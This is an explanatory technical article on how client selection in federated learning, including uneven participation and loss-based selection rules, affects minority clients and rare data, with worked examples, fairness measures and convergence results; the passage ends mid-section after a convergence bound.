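# How Client Selection in Federated Learning Underrepresents Minority Clients and Rare Data

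## Federated learning, client selection and minority clients

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that stay where they were created, such as on phones, in hospitals or in vehicles. A central server sends the current model to the data holders, called clients. Each client trains the model on its own records and sends back the updated version, and the server merges the results. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016) introduced the name and the standard algorithm, federated averaging (FedAvg), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning*, a survey by Avent, Kairouz and colleagues (2019), reports that Google has since used the method in its Gboard phone keyboard and Apple in its QuickType keyboard. It also lists applications in medical imaging and finance.

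In each training round, the server usually works with only a few clients. Client selection is the rule or circumstance that decides which ones. The choice matters because clients have different data. A hospital that treats a rare disease holds examples that hardly any other client has, and a model that seldom trains on them will probably handle them badly.

### One round of FedAvg

Suppose there are K clients, and client k holds n_k examples out of n in total, so that its data share is p_k = n_k / n. Write w for the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The local loss F_k(w) is the average error of model w on client k's examples (lower is better). Training aims to minimise the global objective:

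F(w) = Σ p_k F_k(w), summed over all K clients

With these weights, F(w) is the average error over all examples in the federation, as if the data were pooled. Avent and colleagues divide a round into five steps, which go as follows in FedAvg.

1. The server selects m of the K clients at random. On phones it chooses among devices that are idle, plugged in and on unmetered wi-fi.
2. The server sends the current model w to the selected clients.
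3. Each selected client makes one or more passes over its own data in small batches. After each batch it shifts the parameters a little in the direction that lowers its own loss.
4. The clients return their changed models. The server may drop slow ones once enough others have reported.
5. The server averages the returned models in proportion to the clients' data, and the average becomes the starting model for the next round.

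If the selected clients hold 100, 100 and 200 examples, their models enter the average with weights 0.25, 0.25 and 0.5. Practitioners choose the weights p_k in the objective. Fraboni, Vidal and colleagues (2021) note in *A General Theory for Client Sampling in Federated Learning* that practitioners either count every data point equally, as above, or count every client equally, with p_k = 1/K. For two hospitals with 9,000 and 1,000 scans, the weights are 0.9 and 0.1 under the first convention and 0.5 each under the second.

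### Why only a fraction takes part, and what makes selection unbiased

Communication is the main constraint. McMahan and colleagues assumed that a phone uploads at 1 MB per second or less and takes part in only a few rounds a day. They also found that adding clients to each round soon saves too few rounds to justify the extra traffic. In one experiment they split MNIST, a set of images of handwritten digits, very unevenly over 100 clients and counted the rounds that a small network needed to reach 97% accuracy. It needed 3,275 rounds with one client per round, 664 with ten, and 380 with all 100. Going from ten clients to 100 multiplied the traffic per round by ten but cut the number of rounds by only about 43%.

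In deployed systems, the fraction of clients selected per round can be tiny. Avent and colleagues give 50 to 5,000 devices per round as typical for phone applications, out of a population of a million to ten billion, and most devices in the population never help to train a given model. Federations of institutions, by contrast, have perhaps 2 to 100 clients, nearly all of them always reachable, so the server could include them all.

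Selecting only a few clients need not distort the result. Fraboni and colleagues call a sampling scheme unbiased if the expected combined model, averaged over the random draw, equals the one that full participation would give. This requires each client's expected weight to equal p_k. One method is to draw m times, choosing client k with probability p_k at each draw, and take a plain average. Another is to draw m clients uniformly without repetition and give each the weight (K/m) p_k. The second method works well when all datasets are the same size. When they are not, the weights in a given round need not add up to one. For example, if K is 100 and m is 10, a client with half of all the data would get a weight of 5 whenever it was selected. Fraboni and colleagues therefore recommend the first method unless all clients hold the same amount of data.

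FedAvg as described above is biased when datasets differ in size. If two clients hold 100 and 300 examples and the server selects one at random each round, the selected client determines the whole new model. Each client therefore has an expected weight of 0.5, although their data shares are 0.25 and 0.75. Here the bias favours the smaller client. *Clustered Sampling* (2021) interprets the original algorithm as using the old model in place of each absent client's model. Under that interpretation, the clients' expected weights are proportional to their data, but the expected step shrinks to m/K of its full length, which slows training. When all clients hold the same amount of data, the size-proportional average is unbiased.

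Unbiasedness holds only on average over many rounds. For example, if 10 of 100 clients are of a rare kind and the server draws 10 at random, there is about a 33% chance that it draws none of them in a given round. The definition of unbiasedness also takes the list of K clients as given. *Who Trains Matters* (Morishita, 2026) distinguishes enrolment, which determines which clients the server can ever reach, from participation in a particular round. A server can correct perfectly for participation and still minimise the wrong objective, because F(w) leaves out people whose phones never qualified. Rules that rank clients by loss, data quality or speed add further bias among enrolled clients.

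### How clients' data differ

Client selection matters mainly because clients do not hold random samples of the same pool. Avent and colleagues classify how their data differ. Under label skew, classes occur at different rates across clients. Photographs of kangaroos, for example, come almost entirely from Australia and from zoos. Under feature skew, the inputs themselves vary, as when people write the same words with a different slant or stroke width. Under quantity skew, clients hold different amounts of data. McMahan and colleagues built a federation from Shakespeare's plays with one client for each of 1,146 speaking roles, where many roles had only a few lines and a handful had a great many.

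A shared model has more trouble when the same input calls for different answers on different clients. For example, the best next word after a phrase varies by region and by person, so collecting more data can't produce one answer that is right for everybody. Avent and colleagues suggest that some personalisation, meaning a model adapted to each client, may be essential in such cases.

Most experiments simulate label skew alone. The classic method is the MNIST split above, which sorts the 60,000 images by digit, cuts them into 200 blocks of 300 and gives each client two blocks, so that most clients see only two digits. With ten clients per round, the network needed 664 rounds on this split but only 87 when each client held a random sample. Avent and colleagues still considered it an open question how real federations mix the various kinds of skew, so applying results from such splits to hospitals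 or keyboards requires some caution.

### Four meanings of "minority"

A minority client is one whose data distribution few other clients share, whatever the size of its dataset. Writers on federated learning also use "minority", or a similar term, for clients with little data, for clients that alone hold some class, and for social groups. These definitions often don't cover the same clients.

A new phone whose owner types much like everyone else has a small dataset and a tiny p_k. Thousands of other clients supply the same patterns, so the model would lose almost nothing if the phone never took part.

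At the other extreme are mavericks, which Huang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Is Shapley Value fair?*, define as clients that alone, or with a few others, hold nearly all the data of some class. Their examples are clinics that specialise in AIDS or in amyotrophic lateral sclerosis. Mavericks often hold a lot of data. Huang and colleagues argue that a sole owner needs more data than other clients if the model is to learn its class at all, and their experiments concentrate on mavericks with, for instance, more than half of the data of all selected clients. In their definition, nearly all of a maverick's data belongs to the rare class. *Maverick-Aware Shapley Valuation for Client Selection in Federated Learning* (2024) uses a milder set-up, in which mavericks hold an even share of the common classes as well as the rare class. Such a client therefore has more data than the others, and size-proportional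 averaging gives it more weight whenever it takes part. If it has a problem, it is being selected too seldom or at the wrong time.

Minority clients do not necessarily serve social minorities. If twenty hospitals each treat the same small proportion of patients from an ethnic minority, the federation contains no minority client, and selecting hospitals more evenly will not help those patients. A hospital can also be a minority client because it owns an unusual scanner, regardless of who its patients are. In *Fairness in Federated Learning*, Taik, Chehbouni and Farnadi (2025) reviewed 121 papers and objected that researchers routinely use a minority class in a benchmark to represent a disadvantaged group. Fewer than a tenth of the papers included tests on data from the domain in question. Better accuracy on a rare digit is therefore weak evidence that a method will help disadvantaged patients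 or borrowers.

### Three kinds of fairness and their measures

Participation fairness asks how evenly clients get to take part in training. The usual measure is Jain's index, which Jain, Chiu and Hawe devised in *A Quantitative Measure of Fairness and Discrimination for Resource Allocation* for computer systems. If s_i is the number of rounds in which client i took part, then

J = (Σ s_i)² / (K Σ s_i²)

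The index equals 1 when all counts are equal. If only a fixed fraction of clients is ever selected, each equally often, the index equals that fraction. In *Edge AI in Highly Volatile Environments*, Zaland, Awaysheh and colleagues (2025) simulated 50 clients for 50 rounds, selecting 40% each round. Device speeds never changed, so always choosing the fastest devices selected the same 40% every time and gave an index of exactly 0.400. Random selection gave between 0.96 and 0.98, falling short of 1 by chance.

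The Gini coefficient, which economists use for inequality of wealth, runs the other way, from 0 for perfect equality towards 1. *Fairis* (2026) gives the formula for any set of n values v_i:

G = Σ |v_i − v_j| / (2n Σ v_i), summing over all pairs i, j

Jain's index and the Gini coefficient don't depend on which clients are excluded. If a server with 100 clients permanently excludes 10 minority clients and selects the other 90 equally often, Jain's index is 0.90 and the Gini coefficient is 0.10. These values look respectable, and they would be the same if the 10 excluded clients were ordinary ones chosen at random.

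Performance fairness concerns the finished model. Li, Sanjabi and colleagues (2019), in *Fair Resource Allocation in Federated Learning*, call one model fairer than another if its performance is more uniform across devices, and they mainly measure this by the variance of test accuracy. They do not ask for identical accuracy everywhere, since some clients' data are simply harder. Worst-10% accuracy, the mean accuracy of the lowest-scoring tenth of clients, looks directly at the badly served end. *FedGA* (2025) applies the Gini coefficient to client accuracies. Suppose a model gets 90% of test examples right on each of 90 clients and 50% right on each of the other ten, an average of 86%:

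| Measure | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Variance | mean squared distance from average accuracy | 0.0144 (standard deviation 0.12) |
| Worst-10% accuracy | mean accuracy of the lowest tenth | 0.50 |
| Gini coefficient | G above, applied to accuracies | 0.042 |
| Jain's index | J above, applied to accuracies | 0.981 |

By Jain's index and the Gini coefficient, this model's accuracy is almost perfectly even across clients, although the model is wrong half the time for a tenth of them. Worst-10% accuracy shows the failure so clearly only because the badly served clients make up a tenth of the total. If they made up 2%, better-served clients would fill most of the lowest tenth and raise its average. Variance can be zero even when accuracy is poor, as with a model that is right half the time for every client, which is why Li and colleagues look for more uniform accuracy at the same or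 a similar average.

Behfar and Mortier (2026) argue in *Cumulative Utility Parity for Fair Federated Learning under Intermittent Client Participation* that methods for evening out loss or accuracy tend to assume that clients have comparable chances to take part. Clients that are often offline can then remain underrepresented throughout training even though each round looks fair.

Group fairness compares a model's results across groups of people defined by attributes such as sex or ethnicity. *Federated Learning at the Forefront of Fairness* (Mukhtiar, Mahmood and colleagues, 2025) lists two common measures. Statistical parity difference is the gap between groups in how often the model gives a positive prediction. If it approves 30% of applicants in one group and 20% in another, the difference is 0.10. Equal opportunity difference is the same gap measured only among people whose true outcome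 is positive. If a model detects a disease in 75% of the women who have it and 90% of the men who do, the difference is 0.15.

A model can be equally accurate for every client and still fail on group fairness. For example, two hospitals might each have 800 patients from group A and 200 from group B, with a model that is right for 95% of group A and 70% of group B. Its accuracy is 90% at both hospitals, so the variance across clients is zero, but its error rate is six times as high for group B as for group A.

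### A running example

A model with a single parameter w illustrates these quantities. There are 100 clients with equal amounts of data, so p_k = 0.01 for each. For 90 majority clients the local loss is ½w², which is lowest at w = 0. For 10 minority clients it is ½(w − 1)², which is lowest at w = 1. These clients are a minority only in number, since they hold as much data as the others and the example has no classes or social groups. The example resembles the case where the same input needs different answers on different clients. That case is harder than that of a maverick, whose rare class a single model can often learn without doing worse on the common ones.

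The global objective is

F(w) = 0.9 × ½w² + 0.1 × ½(w − 1)²

Its slope is 0.9w + 0.1(w − 1) = w − 0.1, which is zero at w = 0.1. At that point, each of the 90 majority clients has a loss with slope 0.1 and would lower it by decreasing w, while each of the 10 minority clients has a loss with slope −0.9 and would lower it by increasing w. These slopes sum to zero across the 100 clients.

At w = 0.1, the majority loss is 0.005, the minority loss is 0.405 and the average is 0.045. The variance across clients is 0.0144, the same as in the accuracy case above, because the gap between the two kinds of client is again 0.4. But the Gini coefficient is 0.80, compared with 0.042 for accuracy, because it divides by the average and the average loss is small. Published Gini values for losses are therefore not comparable with those for accuracies.

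Minimising F(w) gives w = 0.1 even if all 100 clients take part in every round, so the minority clients' loss is 81 times the majority's even without client selection. Moving to w = 0.5 would give every client the same loss, 0.125, but would nearly triple the average loss.

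## How uneven participation changes the training objective

The running example assumed that every client takes part equally often. When clients take part at unequal rates and the server simply averages the models it receives, training still converges, but to a model that minimises a different function from F(w). In that function, each client's local loss is weighted in proportion to how often the client takes part, rather than how much data it holds.

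### Deriving the participation-weighted objective

Rahimi and Kalogerias (2025), in *Convergence of Agnostic Federated Averaging*, worked out the weights for a server that knows nothing about its clients' availability. In each round some set A of clients manages to report, with a probability q(A) that the server never learns. The server takes an unweighted mean, so each member of the set gets weight 1/|A|, where |A| is the number of clients in it. Averaging this weight over all possible sets gives client i's participation share:

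π_i = Σ q(A) / |A|, summed over all sets A that contain i

Rahimi and Kalogerias write p_i for this quantity, but π_i avoids confusion with the data share. The shares add up to one. They are also the probabilities of a draw in two stages, which picks a set according to q and then picks one of its members at random. Plain averaging minimises

F_π(w) = Σ π_i F_i(w), summed over all K clients

Suppose a city hospital is online in every round and a rural hospital is online in half of them. When the city hospital reports alone, it gets a weight of 1, and when both report, each gets 0.5. The city hospital's average weight is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75, and the rural hospital's is 0.25. The rural hospital takes part half as often as the city hospital but has only a third of its influence, because it always shares the weight when it reports.

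When exactly m clients report in every round, a client's share simplifies to its probability of taking part divided by m, as Rahimi and Kalogerias (2026) show in their follow-up paper, *FedeRage*. If all K clients report every time, each share is 1/K, regardless of the size of the client's dataset.

Wang and Ji (2023), in *A Lightweight Method for Tackling Unknown Participation Statistics in Federated Averaging*, reached a similar result for a server that divides the sum of the updates by the total number of clients instead of the number that reported. When each client takes part independently with a fixed probability, the clients' shares are exactly proportional to those probabilities. Changing only the divisor would therefore raise the rural hospital's share from a quarter to a third.

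Uneven participation rates disadvantage minority clients only if the rates are related to the data. In the running example, if 45 majority clients and 5 minority clients took part half as often as the rest, the minority's combined share would still be 10%. Wang and Ji argue that rates are often related to the data, because user populations differ in how powerful their devices are. Flat batteries and slow connections can then skew the objective even if no one has chosen a selection rule.

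### What the convergence theorem guarantees

Rahimi and Kalogerias prove that plain averaging converges to the minimum of F_π under three main assumptions:

- Each client's loss is convex, meaning bowl-shaped, with no separate local minima in which training could get stuck.
- The gradients (slopes) that clients compute on small batches of data vary around the true gradient by a bounded amount.
- The gradients themselves are bounded in size.

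They also assume that every client takes the same number H of local steps, and that chance picks the reporting set afresh in each round from the same distribution, whatever the state of the model. After T rounds, the average of the global models produced so far has an expected loss within order 1/√T of the minimum. *FedeRage* gives the full proof and this bound on the gap:

D² / (2ηHT) + η(σ² + G²) + 4ℓηGH

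D is the distance from the starting model to the best one, and η is the step size. σ² bounds the gradient noise, G bounds the gradient size, and ℓ limits how steeply the losses can change. More rounds shrink the first term, while a smaller step size shrinks the other two but enlarges the first. Setting η in proportion to 1/√(TH) balances the terms, and quadrupling the number of rounds then halves the bound.

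All of this concerns the distance to the minimum of F_π. More rounds or smaller steps don't change the shares π_i, so they don't bring the model closer to the minimum of F. *Exact and Linear Convergence for Federated Learning under Arbitrary Client Participation* (2025) notes that FedAvg can miss the true optimum under non-uniform sampling even if the learning rate decreases during training. For strongly convex losses, Morishita derives a "bias floor", a part of the error bound that no number of rounds removes. It grows with the square of the relative error in the clients' weights and with the square of how far their gradients differ. The same imbalance in participation can therefore bias the model more when clients' data are less alike.

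The theorem does not cover neural networks, whose losses are not convex. It also does not cover selection rules that depend on the current model, such as ranking clients by local loss, which need a separate analysis.

### What the skewed-sampling experiment measured

Rahimi and Kalogerias tested plain averaging on MNIST and on a synthetic linear regression. In each round they drew 10 of 100 users without repetition, with weights proportional to exp(−i/10) for user i, so the most favoured user had about 20,000 times the weight of the least favoured. Over five random seeds, plain averaging reached a lower loss than a rule that multiplied each returned model by the user's participation share and by K/m. The gap widened as participation became more skewed.

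This is evidence that plain averaging minimises F_π, but not that it treats rarely available users fairly. The paper evaluates both rules against F_π, which gives the least favoured users almost no weight, so a model can do well by this standard while performing poorly for them.

The competing rule is also weak. It is the (K/m) p_k weighting for uniform selection, which *On the Convergence of FedAvg on Non-IID Data* (2019) analyses, with the participation share in place of p_k. This counts frequency twice, so a user who takes part half as often as another has a quarter of the influence. The multipliers also add up to more than one on average whenever participation is uneven, which inflates the whole model. A correction for uneven participation would divide by the share instead.

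*FedeRage* reports a more informative comparison, because it measures accuracy on test images. Rahimi and Kalogerias split three image datasets over 30 clients with at most two classes each and selected three clients per round for 10,000 rounds. In one setting all clients were equally available, and in the other the three clients with the rarest classes seldom took part. FedAvg's test accuracy changed as follows, averaged over five runs with the standard deviation after the ± sign:

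| Dataset | Equal availability | Rare-class clients seldom available |
|---|---|---|
| FashionMNIST (clothing) | 75.1% ± 5.2 | 61.8% ± 10.4 |
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 79.5% ± 8.7 | 78.2% ± 11.1 |
| CIFAR-10 (objects and animals) | 51.4% ± 2.2 | 50.6% ± 1.5 |

Only the drop on FashionMNIST is larger than the variation between runs. The other two differences are too small to show that the skew reduced average accuracy, although average accuracy is a poor measure of the effect on three of the 30 clients.

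### The running example with unequal rates

In the running example, 90 majority clients have their lowest loss at w = 0 and 10 minority clients at w = 1. If the server trains with a fixed number of clients per round and minority clients take part half as often as the others, the minority's combined share falls from 10% to 5/95, or about 5.3%. Because both kinds of client have equally curved losses, F_π is lowest where w equals that share, so w settles near 0.053.

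| Minority participation rate, relative to majority | Minority's combined share = final w | Minority loss | Majority loss | Average loss, all 100 clients | Participation-weighted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 0.100 | 0.405 | 0.0050 | 0.0450 | 0.0450 |
| Half | 0.053 | 0.449 | 0.0014 | 0.0461 | 0.0249 |
| A quarter | 0.027 | 0.473 | 0.0004 | 0.0477 | 0.0131 |
| Never | 0 | 0.500 | 0 | 0.0500 | 0 |

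At half the rate, the minority loss rises by 11% but the average loss by only 2.5%, because the majority's gains cancel nearly all of the minority's losses. The average loss is 0.045 + ½(w − 0.1)², which is flat at its minimum, w = 0.1, so a small shift in w raises it by only half the square of that shift. The minority loss has a slope of −0.9 at the same point, so it rises almost in proportion to a small decrease in w.

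The last column is the loss the server would measure if it evaluated the model on the participating clients, weighted by how often each takes part. This loss falls as the minority disappears from training and reaches zero when the minority never takes part, so a server that tracks only this number would record a steady improvement.

Unequal participation accounts for only part of the minority's disadvantage in this example. The minority already has a loss of 0.405 when participation rates are equal, and excluding it completely adds 0.095. Exclusion would increase the loss far more for a maverick whose class the model could otherwise learn well.

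Average loss is a better warning sign when many of the clients are affected. Xiang, Ioannidis and colleagues (2026) use an example with two clients in *Resilience Beyond Stationary Client Unavailability*. The clients' losses are lowest at 0 and 100, so the best shared value is 50. They find that FedAvg's expected output is far from 50 for most pairs of participation probabilities. If the client at 0 is available 90% of the time and the client at 100 only 10%, independently of each other, the formula for π_i gives the second client a share of 6%, and the output is about 6. The average loss of the two clients is then 77% higher than at 50, because the neglected client is half of the federation.

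When some clients never enrol, the server cannot compute the average over all clients. Morishita could compute it in a simulation with synthetic data, where the whole target population was known. FedAvg converged quickly, but its loss on that population levelled off substantially above the lowest achievable value, and it ended further from the optimum when enrolment was more selective.

### Absence under uniform sampling

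Even when uniform selection is unbiased, many rounds contain no minority client. For the earlier case of 10 minority clients among 100, with 10 drawn per round, the full distribution is:

| Minority clients in the round | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of rounds | 33% | 41% | 20% | 6% |

A sole maverick fares worse: it is absent from 90% of rounds and has a 12% chance of missing any given 20 consecutive rounds. Absences are even longer in a federation of phones. If the server selects 1,000 of a million phones per round and only ten phones hold some rare kind of data, about 99% of rounds include none of those ten.

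These absences make the model fluctuate. If the selected clients in the running example each train all the way to their own optimum, w equals the minority's fraction of the selected clients after each round, so it is 0 after a third of the rounds and 0.2 or more after a quarter of them. Its average is 0.1, the correct value, but the fluctuation raises the expected loss of both groups by about 0.004. If clients moved only a tenth of the way to their optimum in each round, the increase would be about 0.0002. Smaller steps therefore reduce sampling noise but do not change the displacement caused by unequal rates.

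The size of this noise depends on how the server samples. Fraboni and colleagues link convergence speed to the variance of clients' aggregation weights, so two unbiased schemes can perform differently. *Clustered Sampling* describes variation in how often clients are selected as a leading cause of unstable convergence when clients' data differ. For uniform sampling of m of K clients without repetition, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *On Federated Averaging with Partial Participation under a General Variance Condition*, isolate the sampling error in a term that contains the factor (K − m)/(K − 1). With 100 clients, the factor is 0.91 when 10 are sampled, 0.51 when 50 are, and zero when all are. The term also shrinks with more rounds.

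In *UniVarFL* (2025), FedAvg was less accurate on strongly skewed data when fewer clients took part in each round. Its accuracy on STL-10, a set of photographs in ten classes, was 17.6% with 10% of clients, 21.6% with half and 27.4% with all of them. Random guessing would give about 10%, so all three models were poor.

Taiwo, Nişan and colleagues (2026), in *Federated Learning for Malware Image Classification under Data Heterogeneity*, tracked accuracy from round to round. They converted malicious programs into images, spread them over 50 clients and picked five clients at random each round. To set the label skew, they divided each class randomly among clients using a Dirichlet distribution, where a lower α gives a more uneven split. On the MalImg dataset, which has 25 malware families, accuracy was 99.0% when clients held similar data, 83.9% at α = 0.1 and 47.6% at α = 0.01, where most clients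 hold only one or two families. The standard deviation across five runs grew from 0.3 to 9.0 and then 23.0 percentage points.

Taiwo and colleagues also measured how evenly the clients in each round together covered the classes, and compared this with the model's accuracy after the round. Across their three datasets, the rank correlation was between 0.29 and 0.59, except at α = 0.01, where it was weaker. The amount of data in a round had no consistent relation to accuracy and was often negatively correlated with it, because a few clients with large but lopsided datasets dominated the rounds with the most data. The correlations do not prove that better class coverage improves accuracy, but they fit the explanation that missing classes make the model fluctuate.

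Selecting more clients per round did not always improve accuracy. At α = 0.1, increasing the fraction of clients from 10% to 20% raised accuracy from 83.9% to 92.2%, and including all clients gave 92.1%. At α = 0.01, accuracy was highest, at 56.8%, with 40% of clients, and was only 41.3% with full participation. The differences at α = 0.01 are within the variation between runs, but selection cannot explain the 41.3%, because full participation leaves out no clients. Client drift is a more likely cause. Each client's local steps pull the model towards its own data, and the average of the results is a poor compromise.

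### Absences that balance out

A client can be absent for a long time without changing the training objective if the others are absent equally often. *A Unified Analysis of Federated Learning with Arbitrary Client Participation* (Wang and Ji, 2022) analyses participation over a window of P rounds instead of one round at a time. The participation error disappears from its convergence bound if every client has the same total weight within each window, but an error remains if some clients have less weight however long the window is. Phones that charge at night in different time zones could have equal weight over a one-day window.

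Compulsory waiting times also make participation more even. *Debiasing Federated Learning with Correlated Client Participation* (2024) models clients that differ in availability and must sit out at least R rounds after taking part. FedAvg still converged to a biased model, but longer waits reduced the bias. In the extreme case, where the server needs 10 of 100 clients per round and each must sit out nine rounds, the only possible schedule is a strict rotation, so all clients take part equally often.

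Changes in availability within the window can hurt training even when all clients have equal shares. Xiang and colleagues trained FedAvg on photographs of house numbers with 100 clients, all with the same probability of being available at any moment. That probability rose and fell in a 20-round cycle, with a peak of about 10%. When the researchers raised the parameter that controls the size of the swing from 0.1 to 0.5, training and test accuracy both fell by more than ten percentage points. The larger swing also cut average availability from 9% to 5%, so part of the drop may come from having fewer clients per round.

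### Forgetting between appearances

When a minority client is absent, training on other clients can erase what the model learned from its data. A client with no examples of some class can reduce its own loss by making the model less likely to predict that class, because that prediction is always wrong on its data. Researchers call this forgetting, a term from continual learning, in which a model learns tasks one after another and can lose what it learned from earlier ones. *Flashback* (2024) distinguishes forgetting within a round, when the server averages models trained on different data, from forgetting between rounds, when the next set of clients has different data from the last.

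In the one-parameter model, suppose a sole maverick has just moved w towards its own optimum, and all the other clients pull w towards zero. If each round moves w a tenth of the way to the participants' optimum, 39% of the maverick's contribution remains after nine rounds without it, the average length of its absence. If each round moves w halfway, 0.2% remains. Long local training saves communication, but it moves the model further each round, so a client that rarely participates loses more of its contribution between turns.

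*Preservation of the Global Knowledge by Not-True Distillation in Federated Learning* (2021) tested for forgetting under uniform sampling, with 100 clients, 10 per round and 200 rounds on CIFAR-10. When clients held similar data, the shared model predicted all classes about equally well in each round. With strong label skew (α = 0.1), its accuracy on individual classes varied widely from round to round. The paper measures forgetting as the average gap between each class's peak accuracy and its accuracy at the end of training. A model with a reasonable final average may therefore have recognised a rare class much better in an earlier round, so the choice of when to stop training can determine how well it serves a minority client.

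A client's local training can make the model forget a class even when the client holds a few examples of it. *Towards Fast and Stable Federated Learning* (2023) measured how much of each class local training erased and found that this depended strongly on the number of examples the client held. But in one test, cutting a client's examples of a scarce class to ten, then five, then none made almost no difference to how much of that class the model forgot.

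## How selection by high local loss works

A server can choose clients by how badly the current model performs on their data, rather than leaving participation to chance or circumstance. The best-known rules of this kind select the clients with the highest local loss. When minority clients have the highest losses, these rules give them a larger share of the training than their share of the data, whereas uneven availability tends to give them a smaller one.

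### Why a server would train where the model does badly

Each round costs communication, so a server gains by choosing clients whose training will change the model most. Local loss gives a rough indication of this. If the slope of a client's loss changes by at most L for each unit of change in w, then

(slope of F_k at w)² ≤ 2L (F_k(w) − F_k*)

where F_k* is the lowest loss that any w achieves on client k's data. Cho, Wang and Joshi (2020), in *Client Selection in Federated Learning*, rely on this inequality in their convergence proof. A client close to its own lowest loss has an almost flat slope, so training on it hardly moves the model. In the running example L is 1 and the two sides are equal. At w = 0.1, the slope is 0.1 for a majority client and −0.9 for a minority client, so one step on the minority client moves w nine times as far.

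Because losses are never negative, a low loss guarantees a gentle slope, but a high loss does not guarantee a steep one. If many of a client's labels are wrong, its loss stays high even at the model that fits its data best, where the slope is zero. The server receives F_k(w) but not F_k*, so it cannot distinguish a client whose loss could be reduced from one whose loss would stay high under any model.

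### Sampling users by valuation

Goetz, Malik and colleagues (2019), in *Active Federated Learning*, turned the idea into a selection rule, here called Active FL. Each user's device computes a single number, its valuation, and sends it to the server. The valuation is the total loss on the user's examples divided by √n_k, which equals √n_k times the average loss, F_k(w). A user with 400 messages therefore has the same valuation as a user with four messages whose average loss is ten times as high. The server then fills the places in a round as follows.

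1. It sorts the users by valuation and sets aside the lowest 75%.
2. It draws 90% of the round's participants from the remaining quarter, with probabilities proportional to exp(0.01 v_k), where v_k is the valuation.
3. It draws the other 10% uniformly at random from all users it has not yet picked.

Goetz and colleagues used these percentages and the factor 0.01 in their experiments. The factor is so small that a difference of 10 between two clients' valuations changes their relative odds of selection by only about 10%, so selection depends mainly on the cut-off in the first step.

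Goetz and colleagues expected the rule to help with rare data. When one class is much rarer than the other and the two are hard to separate, examples of the rare class have much higher losses, so the server is more likely to select users who hold more of them. This resembles oversampling, a standard remedy for class imbalance in which the developer repeats rare examples during training. Unlike oversampling, selection by loss does not require the developer to know which class is rare.

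Active FL was tested on two yes-or-no prediction tasks: whether a Reddit comment was labeled "controversial", as 2.1% were, and whether a message in a chat app would receive a sticker in reply. With 200 users per round, Active FL needed 20–70% fewer rounds than uniform selection to train equally good models.

A further test on the Reddit data measured how much is lost by selecting whole users instead of single examples. When a central server could oversample individual positive comments, the model's score rose from 0.559 to 0.615. When the server could only favour users with many positive comments, the score rose from 0.552 to 0.578, less than half as much. Selecting a user for a few rare examples also brings in all of their common ones, which limits how much any client selection rule can help with rare data.

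### Polling a few candidates

Active FL relies on old valuations, because a client sends a new one only after taking part in a round. The server could instead ask clients for their current loss before choosing, but asking all of them would mean sending the model to the whole federation every round. Cho, Wang and Joshi found a compromise in queueing theory, where a dispatcher can keep queues short by checking a few at random and sending each job to the shortest. Their rule, power-of-choice, has three steps.

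1. The server draws d candidates without repetition, choosing client k with probability p_k, its share of the data.
2. It sends them the current model, and each candidate returns its local loss F_k(w).
3. The server trains the m candidates with the highest losses and breaks ties at random.

The server then averages the returned models without weighting them by dataset size, because dataset size already influenced which candidates were drawn. The number of candidates, d, can range from m to K. At d = m the server trains every candidate, so clients are selected at random in proportion to dataset size. At d = K the server polls every client and trains the m clients with the highest losses.

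### Cheaper estimates of the loss

Polling costs d model downloads per round plus a pass over each candidate's data. Cho and colleagues proposed two variants that reduce these costs:

- **Mini-batch losses.** Each candidate estimates its loss on a small random batch of its data. This saves computation but not communication.
- **Stale losses.** Clients that train report their average loss during local training along with their updated models. The server ranks the d candidates by the last value it received from each. It treats clients that have never trained as having infinite loss, so they go to the top of the ranking whenever it draws them. This adds no communication.

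A stale loss can mislead in two ways. The client measured it while its own training was pulling the model towards its data, and other clients have changed the model since. Cho, Gupta and colleagues (2020), in *Bandit-based Communication-Efficient Client Selection Strategies for Federated Learning*, designed a rule called UCB-CS to make better use of old reports. It treats the choice of clients as a bandit problem, named after slot machines, in which a gambler must divide plays between machines that have paid well and machines that are largely untried. The server gives each client an index and trains the m clients with the highest values:

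index_k = p_k × [ A_k / N_k + s √(2 log M / N_k) ]

N_k is the number of rounds in which client k has trained, M is the number of rounds so far, and A_k is the sum of the losses client k has reported. All three are discounted, so older rounds count for less. The number s measures how much the latest reported losses vary. The first term in the brackets is the client's average recent loss, and the second is an exploration term that grows while the client is not training.

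Suppose the discount is 0.7 per round. After ten rounds without client k, A_k and N_k have both shrunk to 2.8% of their former values. Their ratio, the estimated loss, is unchanged, but the exploration term is about six times as large. A client that once reported a low loss will therefore eventually get another turn. The factor p_k delays that turn for small clients, since a client with a tenth of the data needs ten times the value in the brackets to reach the same index. In power-of-choice, dataset size affects only a client's chance of becoming a candidate.

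In the published version, *Towards Understanding Biased Client Selection in Federated Learning* (2022), Cho, Wang and Joshi added an adaptive variant. The server starts with a large d to speed up training and lowers it to m by the end, so the last rounds use random selection.

### The convergence theorem

The theorem in both versions covers any selection rule that depends on the current model. It assumes that every local loss is strongly convex, meaning that it curves upwards by at least some amount μ everywhere. It also assumes limits on how fast gradients change (L), how noisy they are (σ²) and how large their squares can be (G²). Two other quantities describe the data and the selection rule.

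The heterogeneity gap measures how much the clients lose by sharing one model:

Γ = F* − Σ p_k F_k*

F* is the lowest value of the global objective, reached at the model w*. In the running example, every client could reach zero loss on its own and F* is 0.045, so Γ = 0.045.

The selection skew compares the selected clients with the whole federation:

ρ(w, w′) = average of F_k(w′) − F_k* over the clients selected at w, divided by F(w′) − Σ p_k F_k*

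The numerator is an expected value if selection involves chance. The skew depends on two models, w and w′, because the global model keeps changing during local training, after the server has chosen the clients. The theorem uses two extreme values of the skew. One is ρ̄, the smallest value over all pairs of w and w′, and the other is ρ̃, the largest value over w when w′ is fixed at w*. In the proof, ρ̄ gives a lower bound on the progress the selected clients make, and ρ̃ gives an upper bound on how strongly they pull the model away from w* once it is there.

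After T local steps in total, with H of them per round, the expected distance from the minimum, E[F(w_T)] − F*, is at most

(1 / (T + 4L/μ)) × [ 4L(32H²G² + σ²/m) / (3μ²ρ̄) + 8L²Γ/μ² + 2L²D²/μ ] + (8LΓ / 3μ) × (ρ̃/ρ̄ − 1)

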